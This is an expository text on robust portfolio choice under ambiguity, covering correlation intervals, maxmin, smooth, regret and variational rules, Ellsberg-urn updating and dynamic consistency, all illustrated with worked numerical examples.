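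The stocks the investor held in the detailed draw had an average monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.086, against 0.060 for the rest. She held the stock with the highest ratio, 0.167, but also one with a ratio of −0.049. Liu and Zeng explain this with the two-asset rule. The average correlation in the draw was 0.22, so a stock with a ratio near 0.22 × 0.167, or 0.037, had an alpha close to zero relative to the best stock. She tended to drop such stocks. A stock with a clearly negative ratio was easier to use as a short position.

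The worst-case portfolio also had much smaller positions. With A = 1, the ordinary mean-variance portfolio had 614 per cent of wealth in one stock and −259 per cent in another. The worst-case portfolio had 16 and −5 per cent in the same two stocks, and its largest position was 106 per cent.

Liu and Zeng say that the worst-case portfolio has less variance, but this follows from the theorem already described for two assets, not from measurements of later returns.

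Sampling error explains much of the contrast. If all 100 stocks had a true expected excess return of zero, the best combination would still appear to have a monthly Sharpe ratio of about 0.85 over 240 months of normally distributed returns. An investor who trusts the sample therefore takes huge positions based on patterns that are mostly noise, and almost any form of caution would shrink those positions.

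Treating the means as known is a more serious weakness. With 240 months of data, each stock's monthly Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 0.065, slightly more than the average ratio of 0.060 among the 319 stocks. The exercise shows that realistic doubt about correlations is enough to make an investor drop most of the available stocks, but it is much weaker evidence about which 20 she should keep.

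### Why other kinds of doubt lead to equal weights

Pflug and Pohl compare two kinds of doubt for an investor who must put all her wealth in risky assets and can't sell short. Doubting only how the assets move together leads her to the single-asset portfolio described earlier. If she doubts the whole joint distribution of returns, her set contains every joint distribution within a given Wasserstein distance of her estimate. This distance is the smallest average amount by which returns have to change to turn one distribution into the other. As the permitted distance grows, her best portfolio approaches equal amounts invested in every asset.

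A simple example with no penalty for risk shows why doubt about the whole distribution favours equal weights. Suppose three assets have estimated excess returns of 10, 6 and 4 per cent, and the true figures could be lower by a total of κ percentage points, divided among the assets in any way. In the worst case, the whole reduction falls on the largest holding, so the investor's expected return drops by κ times her largest weight.

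| Portfolio | Worst case, κ = 2 | Worst case, κ = 6 | Worst case, κ = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in asset 1 | 8.0% | 4.0% | −2.0% |
| Half in each of assets 1 and 2 | 7.0% | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| A third in each asset | 6.0% | 4.7% | 2.7% |

An investor who has little doubt about her estimates chooses the asset with the highest one. If she doubts them a lot, the differences between them hardly matter, and she does best by keeping her largest holding as small as possible. Pflug and Pohl's investor also cares about losses in the worst few per cent of cases, so the worst distribution for her concentrates the damage in those cases, though still on her largest holding.

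When only the dependence between assets is uncertain, the worst case can only remove the benefit of combining them; it cannot reduce the return on any single asset. The investor still knows which asset is best on its own, so if she cannot rely on diversification, she has no reason to hold the others. Pflug and Pohl describe the difference in terms of information, since equal weights require none, while choosing a single asset requires full knowledge of each asset's own distribution.

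They illustrate both effects with daily returns in 2016 on six stock indices, for the United States, Japan, China, the eurozone, Britain and India. An investor who has no doubt about the joint distribution puts more than half her wealth in the S&P 500. That share falls to one sixth as her doubt about the joint distribution grows, but rises towards 100% if she doubts only the dependence and that doubt grows. The example shows the direction of each effect better than its size, because the S&P 500 was the best performer in that single year and their method for limited doubt about dependence is only approximate.

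Equal weights also depend on the requirement to invest everything in risky assets. In the simple case above, an investor allowed to hold the riskless asset would hold only that asset once κ exceeded 20, because even the equally weighted portfolio would then have a negative worst case.

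## Trading over time and learning from data

An investor who can trade continuously needs priors about the whole path of prices up to her horizon, rather than about a single return. Ismail and Pham let the correlation vary over time in any way within its interval. Each possible course of the correlation gives one prior.

The ambiguity would hardly last without the assumption that the correlation can change over time. Someone who watches two prices continuously can measure their correlation over any period, however short, by adding up the products of very many tiny price changes. If she were sure that the correlation was constant, she would know it almost at once, although timing problems in real price data make this slower in practice. If it can change, she may know its past values exactly and still be uncertain about its future ones.

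For the same reason, priors in the set can be mutually singular, meaning that each gives probability one to a set of paths that the other rules out. If the correlation stays at 0.2 all year, the correlation measured from the year's prices is certain to be 0.2. If it stays at 0.7, the measured correlation is certain to be 0.7, so no path is possible under both priors. Priors that differ only in the mean are not mutually singular over a finite period, since any path that could come from a mean excess return of 6 per cent could also come from one of 2 per cent. Much of continuous-time finance starts from one reference distribution and reweights its paths, which fails when no single distribution covers all the priors.

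### One constant worst case

Ismail and Pham prove that the worst case is still a single constant covariance matrix, which minimises the squared Sharpe ratio of the market, m′Σ⁻¹m. The same matrix is the worst case in the one-period problem, so the three cases for two assets still apply.

Let Σ be that matrix and S the best Sharpe ratio under it. Suppose the investor starts with wealth of 1, the riskless rate is zero, and she wants the highest worst-case value of expected final wealth minus A/2 times its variance after T years. When her wealth is X, the amounts she invests are

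(K − X)·Σ⁻¹m, where K = 1 + exp(S²T)/A.

In the earlier example, the assets have excess returns of 10 and 6 per cent and volatilities of 20 per cent, and A = 5. If the correlation can vary over time between 0.2 and 0.7, its least favourable value is 0.6, S is 0.5, and Σ⁻¹m is 2.5 for the stronger asset and 0 for the weaker. Over one year K is 1.257, so the investor starts with 0.64 in the stronger asset. If her wealth rises to 1.1 she cuts the position to 0.39, and if it falls to 0.9 she raises it to 0.89. Her wealth can approach K but never reach it. Her guaranteed gain, net of the penalty for variance, is (exp(S²T) − 1)/(2A), or 2.84 per cent, compared with 2.50 per cent if she could not rebalance.

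The proof relies on her expected wealth being the same under every prior. Over a short time dt, her positions earn (K − X)·m′Σ⁻¹m·dt on average, which is S²dt times the gap between her wealth and the ceiling. This average does not depend on the actual correlation, so the expected gap shrinks at the rate S² and her expected gain over the year is always 5.7 per cent.

The correlation can hurt her only by raising the variance of her portfolio. At every moment she holds a positive multiple of the one-period worst-case portfolio, whose variance is at least as high at the least favourable correlation as at any other in the interval. A correlation that stays at that value all year is therefore a worst case for her strategy. Her strategy is also the best one for an investor who knows that the correlation will stay there, so the strategy and the constant correlation form a saddle point.

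### Uncertain means and changing sets

When the means are uncertain too, expected wealth depends on the prior, because a higher mean closes the gap faster. Pham and colleagues prove that the investor can still solve the problem in two steps. She first finds the constant means and correlations that minimise the squared Sharpe ratio, then trades as though she were sure of them.

Pham and colleagues need a less direct proof when the mean is uncertain. The proof uses a running total: the investor's expected wealth so far, minus the penalty for its variance, plus the gain she can still guarantee in the time left. When only the correlation is uncertain, this total never falls, whichever prior is true. When the mean is uncertain, it can fall. If the asset does far better than in the worst case, her wealth gets close to its ceiling early and she sells most of her holdings. The further gain she counted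 on then shrinks to zero as the time runs out. Pham and colleagues therefore compare the total only at the start and the finish, and show that it ends at least as high as it began.

With an ellipsoid of radius d around the estimated means, the factor 1 − d/S from the one-period problem reappears, and S − d replaces S in the formula for K. In the example, d = 0.2 lowers the starting position from 0.64 to 0.33.

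The set can also change with time. Pham and colleagues allow correlations and means to be estimated from a rolling window of past returns, and they allow the investor to take learning into account. Suppose she knows that the range for the correlation will narrow from 0.2–0.7 to 0.2–0.4 after six months. The least favourable correlation is 0.6 for the first half of the year and 0.4 for the second, so she owns only the stronger asset for the first six months and then buys some of the weaker one.

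Learning about the mean is much slower than learning about the correlation, because observing prices more often does not help. Guan, Jia and Liang (2024), in *Robust Portfolio Selection under State-dependent Confidence Set*, study an investor with exponential utility who updates her beliefs about the mean by Bayes' rule and guards against every mean in a confidence set that moves and shrinks as returns come in. She combines the best holding for the worst mean in the current set with a hedge, because today's return will also change tomorrow's estimate. Depending on the data, she buys, sells or trades only a little. Trading only a little resembles the one-period investor's refusal to trade when the interval contains zero.

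As her uncertainty falls, she takes more risk. Suppose we ignore the hedge, and take an estimated excess return of 6 per cent, a volatility of 20 per cent and A = 5. An investor who allows for one standard error then holds 10 per cent of her wealth in the asset after 25 years of data. If the estimate stays the same, she holds 20 per cent after 100 years. She would hold 30 per cent if she were certain of the estimate.

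### Why she may abandon the plan

The mean-variance strategy has a defect unrelated to ambiguity. If the investor solves the problem again halfway through the year, starting from her current wealth, she usually gets a different answer. The table gives her holdings of the stronger asset as a percentage of her initial wealth.

| Wealth after six months | Holding under the original plan | Holding if she plans afresh |
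|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 89% | 57% |
| 1.03 | 57% | 57% |
| 1.10 | 39% | 57% |

The two plans agree only when her wealth is what she expected. An investor who knew that the correlation was 0.6 would have the same table.

The variance of final wealth, seen from the start, has two components: the average variance still to come after six months, and the spread between good and bad first halves. Under the original plan, she reduces the second component by taking more risk after a loss and less after a gain, which brings the average outcomes of the two kinds of year closer together. After six months, only the variance still to come matters to her, so she no longer has a reason to take extra risk because of an earlier loss.

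The 2.84 per cent is therefore worth having only if something commits her to the plan, such as fixed instructions to a manager. An investor with exponential utility needs no such commitment, and she keeps 50 per cent of her initial wealth in the stronger asset whatever happens to prices. The two criteria agreed for a single period because returns were normal, but final wealth under the mean-variance plan is not normally distributed, since it has an upper limit and a long tail of losses.

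### News about the urn

Ambiguity causes a different kind of reversal when a maxmin chooser receives news. Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, illustrate it with Ellsberg's three-colour urn. They suppose that the probability b of black lies between ⅙ and ½, so the urn holds between 15 and 45 black balls. Before the draw, a bet on "red or yellow" is worth ½ at worst and a bet on "black or yellow" is worth ⅔. A maxmin chooser therefore takes "black or yellow", and then learns that the ball drawn is not yellow.

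The most obvious response is prior-by-prior updating, in which she applies Bayes' rule to each prior separately. Once she learns that the ball is not yellow, a prior that gave black the probability b gives red the probability ⅓/(⅓ + b), which is between 0.4 and 0.67. Her bet now wins only on black and is worth 0.33, while the bet she turned down wins on red and is worth 0.4, so she wishes she had taken the other bet. If the ball had been yellow, both bets would have won. So whatever she learns, she will find "red or yellow" at least as good as the bet she chose.

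Someone who does not foresee this can pay for trades that leave her worse off. Suppose the prize is $100, utility is proportional to money, and she begins with the bet on "red or yellow". She pays $5 to exchange it for "black or yellow", which raises her lowest expected value from $50 to $66.67. If she then learns that the ball is not yellow, she pays another $5 to change back, because the lowest expected value is now $40 for red and $33.33 for black. She ends up with the payoff of her original bet, less $5 if the ball is yellow and $10 if it is not.

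Someone who does foresee it would prefer not to hear the news. If she doesn't hear it, she keeps "black or yellow", which has a known ⅔ chance of winning. If she does, she would switch to red, so she would win exactly when the ball was red or yellow, which she values at ½. She would therefore pay up to $16.67 to avoid hearing the news, even though it is free.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed a different rule, maximum-likelihood updating, in 1993. The person keeps only the priors under which the news was most likely and applies Bayes' rule to those. "Not yellow" was most likely if the urn held 45 black balls, so only that prior survives and black now has a probability of 0.6. The next table compares the two rules and includes two more bets that pay nothing if the ball is yellow.

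| Bet | Value before the news | After "not yellow", prior by prior | After "not yellow", maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red or yellow | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Black or yellow | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Red | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Black | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

Maximum-likelihood updating preserves her choice of "black or yellow" but reverses her choice of red over black, which prior-by-prior updating preserves. It also makes her certain of the number of black balls after one draw, which is surely too little evidence for that.

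Once yellow is ruled out, both pairs of bets become a choice between $100 on red and $100 on black. Under any rule that makes her choice depend only on what can still happen, she must choose the same color in both pairs, so she has to reverse one of the two usual Ellsberg choices.

### Rectangular sets

Epstein and Schneider keep prior-by-prior updating and change the set of priors instead. Their central axiom, dynamic consistency, requires that if two acts are identical until tomorrow, and the first will be at least as good as the second tomorrow in every state, then the first is at least as good today. They prove that a person who satisfies the maxmin axioms at every date, and some milder conditions, is dynamically consistent exactly when her set of priors is rectangular and she updates it prior by prior.

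A rectangular set starts from a range of probabilities for the next piece of news and a range for what follows each possible piece of news, and it contains every combination of them. In the urn, the probability of yellow runs from ⅙ to ½, and the probability of red once yellow is excluded runs from 0.4 to 0.67. In the original set, these two probabilities rise and fall together, because fewer yellow balls mean more black ones and so a lower chance of red among the non-yellow balls. The rectangular set also includes combinations that the original set excludes, such as few yellow balls with a high chance of red among the non-yellow balls.

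The person can now work backwards from the end. After hearing "not yellow", she values red at 0.4 and black at ⅓. Since yellow wins on either bet, the worst probability of yellow is the lowest, ⅙. The bets are therefore worth:

- red or yellow: ⅙ + ⅚ × 0.4 = 0.50
- black or yellow: ⅙ + ⅚ × ⅓ = 0.44

She takes "red or yellow" at the start and never regrets it. But this is the opposite of the usual answer in Ellsberg's problem, so she becomes consistent by giving up one of the two choices the theory was meant to explain. The larger set also lets the probability of red vary from 0.20 to 0.56, although she knows that exactly a third of the balls are red.

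The enlargement also depends on the order of the news. If she were going to learn first whether the ball was red, the original set would already be rectangular and she could keep it. It would be odd if her view of what the urn might contain depended on which question someone will answer first. Epstein and Schneider reply that the set in the formula also reflects her reasoning backwards from later choices, so it is not simply a list of the compositions she thinks possible. They accept that dynamic consistency is problematic for the urn.

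They find it natural where people already describe uncertainty one step at a time. One example is a random walk that rises or falls by one unit each period, where the probability of rising may be anywhere in a fixed interval at every step. Any such description produces a rectangular set, even if the range for the next step depends on the past. In another example, a large forecast error widens the range for the next period's mean, and the effect fades gradually. An investor can therefore learn from data, and lose confidence after surprises, without becoming inconsistent.

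Ismail and Pham let the correlation vary over time, and their set of models is rectangular because any correlation now can be followed by any path of the correlation later. A set that contained only constant correlations would not be rectangular.

Allowing every combination can make the worst case implausibly bad. Suppose an asset's mean excess return may be up to 4 percentage points above or below its estimate, and an investor plans to own one unit this year and short one unit next year. If the mean is the same in both years, any error cancels and her expected total is zero. In the rectangular set, the mean can be 4 points below the estimate in the first year and 4 points above it in the second, so her worst expected total is a loss of 8 points. *Duality and Policy Evaluation in Distributionally Robust Bayesian Diffusion Control* (2025) criticises such models as overconservative because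 they let the adversary choose a new worst case at every moment. It instead uses a single uncertainty set around the investor's prior for the whole period, but the problem can then no longer be solved step by step.

When the correlation is uncertain, allowing the larger set of possibilities does not lower the value the investor can guarantee, because the worst case is a constant correlation, which would also belong to the smaller set.

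Other models of ambiguity face similar restrictions. *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko, 2022) finds that the smooth ambiguity model needs a condition much like rectangularity. *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (Marinacci, Principi and Stanca, 2023) shows that if a person values consumption plans step by step and a standard version of monotonicity holds, her aversion to ambiguity must be constant in absolute terms, meaning that adding the same utility to every outcome does not change it. Maxmin satisfies this condition. A theory in which people mind ambiguity less as their prospects improve does not, so it has to give up either the step-by-step valuation or that version of monotonicity.

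### The dispute over rationality

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, conclude from problems like these that Ellsberg's choices are mistakes. They reject the claim that ambiguity aversion is a rational response to poor information, but not its use as a description of what people do in experiments. One consequence of ambiguity aversion is aversion to free information, which they think most economists would call absurd.

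The working-paper version, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008), applies a test of rationality that Gilboa and Schmeidler themselves had suggested. Under this test, a choice is rational if the person does not regret it after someone explains the analysis to her without giving her new information. A person might defend her choices between Ellsberg's bets, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein think she would be embarrassed to see what those choices imply once she has to act in stages.

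In one of their examples, a person can bind herself to a plan and so does not fear information. In terms of the urn used here, she may first pay a fee so that a yellow ball will win her $100. She then learns whether the ball is yellow, and if it isn't, she bets on red or black. If she paid the fee, her plan is to bet on "black or yellow", so she must choose black; otherwise, her plan is to bet on red. When she chooses, she can't recover any fee she paid and knows the ball isn't yellow, so she faces the same choice either way. Yet she bases it on whether she paid, which is the sunk-cost fallacy.

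Al-Najjar and Weinstein also deny that a set of priors is a belief in the usual sense. In economic models, people change their beliefs only when they learn new facts. An ambiguity-averse person either changes her "beliefs" for other reasons or foresees that she will interpret the evidence in a way she now rejects.

They explain Ellsberg's choices as a habit learned outside the laboratory, where the person offering a bet may know more about the odds or be able to alter them, so avoiding bets with unknown odds is sensible. People keep this habit in the experiment, even though nobody can manipulate the urn. If so, ambiguity aversion should be weaker where manipulation is plainly impossible, which a theory based on taste gives no particular reason to expect.

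The journal published several replies. In one, *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring agreed that the existing literature had not shown Ellsberg's choices to be rational. He argued that a rational person seeks options that perform well across her priors, and that the other options available can legitimately affect which ones do. In another reply, Marciano Siniscalchi saw the strange results as trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's *Rejoinder* (2009) credited Bewley, Gilboa and Schmeidler with exposing real weaknesses in the Bayesian approach, which does not explain what makes a belief reasonable or how people should form one.

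A person who makes both of Ellsberg's usual choices must either depart from one of her plans or let her decision depend on what would have happened if the ball had been yellow. Information aversion is the less damaging of the two consequences, because she dislikes the choice she will make after the news, and the news would do her no harm if she could leave binding instructions. Plenty of people avoid situations in which they expect to choose badly. The sunk-cost example is harder to excuse, because black was attractive only as a complement to yellow, and yellow is no longer possible.

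The fallback view that ambiguity aversion is merely a common bias is also hard to defend. Al-Najjar and Weinstein point out that people in the same models are assumed to calculate optimal portfolios and lifetime savings plans without error, so it would be strange for them to make one elementary mistake and no others.

Most of this criticism does not apply to the investor with an uncertain correlation. Her set of priors is rectangular from the start, so if she has exponential utility, she never reverses a plan and never gains by ignoring prices. But if her interval for the correlation is fixed, she never learns from data. After a year in which the measured correlation stayed close to 0.3, she still allows for anything from 0.2 to 0.7.

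## How large the set should be, and less pessimistic rules

An investor who takes her range of correlations from past returns has to decide how wide to make it, and the width can determine whether she owns an asset. In the running example, the two assets have excess returns of 10 and 6 per cent and volatilities of 20 per cent, and A = 5. She drops the weaker asset whenever her range includes a correlation of 0.6.

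### An interval from past returns

Liu and Zeng and Jiang and colleagues both build the range with a standard method due to the statistician Ronald Fisher. A sample correlation r is awkward to use directly, because its sampling error is lopsided and depends on the true correlation. Fisher's transformation,

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)),

largely removes both problems. If returns are jointly normal, z is approximately normal around the same function of the true correlation, with variance 1/(n − 3) for a sample of n returns.

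Suppose the sample correlation is 0.45 over 60 monthly returns. Then z is 0.485 and its standard error is 1/√57, or 0.132. A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of z, from 0.225 to 0.744, which corresponds to correlations from 0.22 to 0.63. This range includes 0.6, so the investor puts half her wealth in the stronger asset and nothing in the weaker one.

With 250 returns and the same sample correlation, the interval runs from 0.35 to 0.54. She now holds 47.8 per cent in the stronger asset and 4.0 per cent in the weaker, although her estimates of the two assets are the same as before. Her choice also depends on the confidence level, as the next table shows.

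| Confidence level | Upper limit, 60 returns | Weaker asset held | Upper limit, 250 returns | Weaker asset held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.52 | 5.6% | 0.48 | 7.6% |
| 80% | 0.57 | 1.9% | 0.51 | 5.9% |
| 95% | 0.63 | 0 | 0.54 | 4.0% |
| 99% | 0.68 | 0 | 0.57 | 2.2% |

With 60 returns, the investor owns some of the weaker asset at any confidence level below about 88 per cent and none at higher levels. The maxmin axioms give no reason to choose 95 per cent over 80. The 95 per cent level is a convention about how often a method may miss the true value, and it is set without regard to the losses a miss would cause.

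In this example the investor loses little if the set does not contain the true correlation. When she owns both assets, her guarantee fails only if the true correlation is above the upper limit, which happens in about one sample in forty. The portfolio based on 250 returns guarantees her the equivalent of 2.51 per cent in extra riskless return as long as the true correlation is at most 0.54. If it is 0.6, the portfolio is still worth 2.49 per cent.

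The stated confidence level can also be wrong. Hu (2026), in *Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection*, shows that the sampling error in a mean-variance problem depends on the first four moments of returns, so frequent extreme returns make the results less reliable even if the means and variances are unchanged. They also make a sample correlation less reliable. If returns follow a joint Student's t distribution with six degrees of freedom, the large-sample variance of z is twice what Fisher's formula gives. The interval from 250 returns then widens to between 0.30 and 0.58, and the investor's holding of the weaker asset falls from 4.0 to 1.6 per cent.

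With many assets, she must also decide whether the confidence level applies to each correlation or to all of them together. A hundred stocks have 4,950 correlations, so about 250 of the separate 95 per cent intervals will miss the true value. A simple way to cover all the correlations at once is to make each interval about 2.25 times as wide on Fisher's scale. Liu and Zeng also mention limiting the sum of squared errors across all pairs, which excludes the case where every estimate is badly wrong.

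Widening the set usually hurts the investor less than its effect on a fixed portfolio suggests, because she can change her portfolio. *Correlation Ambiguity, Diversification Fragility, and Insurance Pricing* (2026) makes this point about an insurer that is unsure how its underwriting losses move with its investments. The paper measures how much ambiguity hurts the insurer at given positions, relative to the midpoint of the correlation interval, and notes that the insurer can reduce this harm by changing its positions. In the running example, moving from a known correlation of 0.45 to the interval from 0.2 to 0.7 lowers the worst-case value of the original portfolio by 0.22 percentage points, but the investor is only 0.07 points worse off after she changes her portfolio.

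### Balls around the data

A correlation interval describes doubt about one parameter. Much recent work instead uses a Wasserstein ball, which contains every distribution within a given Wasserstein distance, the radius, of the empirical distribution. In the empirical distribution, every past return is equally likely to occur again. According to *Certified High-Dimensional Wasserstein Robust Portfolio Optimization* (2026), an investor who uses a radius of zero trusts the sample completely. As the radius grows without limit, the ball expands to include every distribution on the possible returns, so only the worst possible outcome matters.

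*Comparing Mixture, Box, and Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) contrasts the Wasserstein ball with two kinds of set that only change the probabilities of the observed scenarios. The ball also allows for returns that have never occurred, which matters to someone worried about a crash worse than any in her data. Relative entropy, another common measure of the difference between distributions, does not allow this, because it puts a continuous distribution infinitely far from any finite sample. Pflug and Pohl leave relative entropy out of their analysis because the empirical distribution does not converge to the true one under it.

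*Multi-period Mean-Expectile Portfolio Optimization under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2026) cites results that, with a suitable radius, the ball contains the true distribution with high probability. But when there are many assets, the required radius shrinks slowly as the sample grows. With ten assets, halving it takes roughly a thousand times as much data.

*Bayesian Distributionally Robust Merton Problem with Nonlinear Wasserstein Projections* (2025) sets the radius so that the set is likely to cover the parameter that determines the best strategy, rather than the whole distribution. In simulations, the strategy's shortfall against an investor who knew the truth was fairly stable around that radius and grew when the radius was much larger. So the exact radius may not matter much, but the investor still has to choose a probability of coverage.

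An investor also can't use a ball to express doubt about the correlation alone. With the means and volatilities of the running example, a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.45 is 2.5 percentage points away from one with a correlation of 0.6, if we measure distance by the root-mean-square change in returns. A ball around the first distribution that is large enough to include the second also includes the first with the stronger asset's mean lowered by 2.5 points. A maxmin investor with that ball holds about 31 per cent in the stronger asset and 11 per cent in the weaker, compared with 45.8 and 9.4 per cent if she had no doubts. If she doubted only the correlation, she would hold 50 per cent in the stronger asset and nothing in the weaker.

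Her portfolio depends as well on how she measures a change in several returns at once. For a given radius, the ball lowers her worst-case expected return by the radius times a measure of the size of her holdings:

- If she adds up the changes in the separate returns, that measure is her largest holding.
- If she uses the ordinary straight-line distance, it is the square root of the sum of her squared holdings.
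- If she counts only the largest change, it is the sum of her holdings, ignoring signs.

If an investor must put all her wealth in risky assets and can't sell short, her holdings, as shares of her wealth, add up to 1. If she measures a change in expected returns only by the largest change for any one asset, the worst case lowers every portfolio's expected return by the same amount, so a larger radius doesn't change how she ranks portfolios by worst-case expected return.

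In *Wasserstein penalisation as an endogenous breadth constraint in penalised mean-variance portfolio selection*, Chen (2026) studies the same kind of investor with the straight-line distance. When she subtracts the charge from an ordinary mean-variance objective, choosing the radius amounts to choosing an effective number of holdings, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. A portfolio split equally between two assets has two effective holdings, and one split 90/10 has about 1.2. The equivalence doesn't hold when the radius also tightens a minimum-return requirement.

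On panels of Chinese shares, an ordinary mean-variance portfolio achieved about five sixths of the robust portfolio's gain when its diversification tracked the robust portfolio's past level. Chen concludes that managers should choose and report the effective number of holdings directly. That is sensible advice for this kind of investor, who can judge whether she wants twenty holdings or fifty much more easily than she can judge the set's radius.

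### Averaging over the set

Maxmin ignores how plausible each prior in the set is. A Bayesian assigns the priors probabilities, and when the means are known, the correlation affects her portfolio only through its average. She therefore holds 45.8 and 9.4 per cent even if she gives correlations of 0.2 and 0.7 equal probability and rules out everything in between.

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a rule that keeps the probabilities but lets the decision-maker dislike the uncertainty. Let μ(p) be the probability she gives to prior p. She values an option f at

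μ(p₁)·φ(expected utility of f under p₁) + μ(p₂)·φ(expected utility of f under p₂) + …

where φ is an increasing function. If φ is a straight line, she is a Bayesian. If φ is concave, she dislikes options whose expected utility varies from one prior to another, just as a concave utility function makes a person dislike varying payoffs.

Suppose the probability of red in Ellsberg's Urn I is either 0.4 or 0.6, both equally likely, and φ(x) = −exp(−λx). A Bayesian values a bet on red the same as a known 50 per cent chance of winning. With λ = 10, the bet is worth a known chance of 45.7 per cent, and with λ = 50, it is worth 41.4 per cent. As λ rises further, the bet's value approaches 40 per cent, the maxmin value.

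Jiang and colleagues apply the smooth rule to an investor with exponential utility, normal returns and an uncertain correlation. They use φ(x) = −(−x)^(1+γ), up to a constant factor, where x is her expected utility, which is negative, and γ measures her aversion to ambiguity. The table gives her holdings in the running example if she considers every correlation from 0.2 to 0.7 equally likely.

| Ambiguity aversion γ | Stronger asset | Weaker asset | Correlation that would justify these holdings |
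|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Bayesian) | 45.8% | 9.4% | 0.45 |
| 10 | 45.9% | 8.9% | 0.46 |
| 100 | 46.9% | 6.2% | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 49.1% | 1.5% | 0.58 |
| No upper limit (maxmin) | 50% | 0 | 0.60 |

The Bayesian and the investor with γ = 10 hold almost the same portfolio, because the correlation has little effect on expected utility when the weaker asset is a small part of the portfolio. Only an investor with a very large γ would choose a portfolio close to the maxmin one.

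Jiang and colleagues report that under the smooth rule the investor's portfolio is never correlation-invariant and shows no inertia. Their proof assumes that a correlation-invariant portfolio is never the best one for any correlation in the set. Their earlier result implies that, under this assumption, a maxmin investor would never hold a correlation-invariant portfolio either, so the proof does not support the intended comparison between the two rules.

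A direct argument supports most of the claim. The smooth investor holds the ordinary portfolio for a weighted average of the possible correlations, with larger weights on the correlations that give her portfolio more variance. Expected return is the same at every correlation, so the weights depend only on her holdings. Her holdings thus determine the average correlation, and the two together determine the expected returns for which the portfolio is best. So no portfolio can be best for two different combinations of expected returns, which rules out inertia for any number of assets.

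The investor rarely chooses a portfolio whose variance is the same at every correlation. She has such a portfolio if she holds none of the weaker asset, so the weighted average correlation is then the plain average, 0.45. This average equals the least favourable correlation only if the weaker asset's excess return is exactly 4.5 per cent. At 4.4 per cent she shorts a little of the asset, and at 4.6 per cent she buys a little, whereas the maxmin investor holds none at any excess return from 2 to 7 per cent.

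### Minimising regret

An investor may care less about her worst result than about how much she loses by not knowing the correlation. Her regret at a given correlation is the value of the best portfolio for that correlation minus the value of her own. Minimax regret selects the portfolio whose largest regret across the correlations in the set is lowest.

The largest regret is always at one end of the interval, because regret is a convex function of the correlation. It is the value of the best portfolio for a known correlation, which is convex in that correlation, minus the value of a fixed portfolio, which is linear in it. So the investor needs to consider only 0.2, where she regrets owning too little of the weaker asset, and 0.7, where she regrets not shorting it.

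She does best by making the two regrets equal, because if one were larger, a small change in her holdings could reduce it. The best portfolio is worth 2.92 per cent at a correlation of 0.2 and 2.55 per cent at 0.7. For the regrets to be equal, the value of her portfolio must also fall by 0.37 percentage points between the two correlations. That fall is Aw₁w₂σ₁σ₂ times the width of the interval, or 0.1w₁w₂, so w₁w₂ must be about 0.037. The ordinary portfolio for a known correlation of about 0.48 satisfies this condition, with 46.2 per cent in the stronger asset and 8.0 per cent in the weaker.

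| Rule | Holdings | Value at 0.2 | Value at 0.7 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | 50% and 0 | 2.50% | 2.50% | 0.42 points |
| Bayesian, average 0.45 | 45.8% and 9.4% | 2.79% | 2.36% | 0.19 points |
| Minimax regret | 46.2% and 8.0% | 2.75% | 2.39% | 0.16 points |

Maxmin has by far the largest regret because it takes no account of the diversification available at low correlations. Like maxmin, minimax regret uses no probabilities, but it gives almost the same portfolio as the Bayesian average.

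Its weakness is that options the investor would never choose can affect her choice. Suppose her fund bans short sales. She was not selling anything short, but the ban lowers the value of the best portfolio at 0.7 to 2.50 per cent, so she regrets less at that end. She therefore raises her holding of the weaker asset from 8.0 to 9.1 per cent. The same ban leaves the maxmin portfolio unchanged.

The result also depends on whom she compares herself with when she measures regret. In the example, it is someone who knows the correlation but not next year's returns. *Distributionally Robust Regret Minimization* (Bitar, 2024) uses a stricter comparison, with someone who knows the actual outcome in advance, and minimises the highest expected regret over a Wasserstein ball of distributions. When the objective is linear, this highest expected regret equals the expected regret under the distribution at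 the ball's centre, plus a term that draws the solution towards the centre of the feasible region as the ball's radius grows.

### Between the best and the worst case

The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested in 1951 that a decision-maker should weigh the worst case against the best. The modern form of his rule, called alpha-maxmin, values an option at α times its lowest expected utility over the set plus (1 − α) times its highest. The rule is the same as maxmin when α = 1, and it considers only the best case when α = 0.

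When the investor applies the same weights to her mean-variance criterion, with α = 0.75, she values a portfolio that owns both assets as if the correlation were 0.575, because the worst correlation for that portfolio is 0.7 and the best is 0.2. If she shorts the weaker asset, the worst is 0.2 and the best is 0.7, so she uses 0.325. She therefore behaves like a maxmin investor with the interval from 0.325 to 0.575, and holds 48.9 and 1.9 per cent in the two assets. At α = ½ the interval shrinks to its midpoint, and she holds the Bayesian portfolio. For any α above ½ she still shows inertia, but over a narrower range of expected returns.

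Variational preferences replace the boundary of the set with a gradual penalty. Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini introduced them in 2006. An option is worth

the minimum, over all priors p, of its expected utility under p + c(p),

where the cost c(p) is higher for less plausible priors. Maxmin is the case in which c(p) is zero inside the set and infinite outside it.

Suppose the investor considers 0.45 the most plausible correlation and applies a penalty to other values that grows with the square of their distance from it. The penalty is 0.05 percentage points at 0.35 and 0.55, and 0.20 points at 0.25 and 0.65. Under the mean-variance criterion, she then acts as if the correlation were 0.51 and holds 46.9 per cent in the stronger asset and 6.2 per cent in the weaker one. When the position in the weaker asset is very small, the correlation hardly affects the value of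 the criterion, so the worst case stays close to 0.45. She therefore has a reason to buy at least a little of the weaker asset, and the inertia disappears.

In multiplier preferences, which Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed for macroeconomics, the cost is θ times the relative entropy between p and a reference distribution q. If utility is the portfolio's return itself and q is normal, the minimum works out as

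expected return − variance/(2θ).

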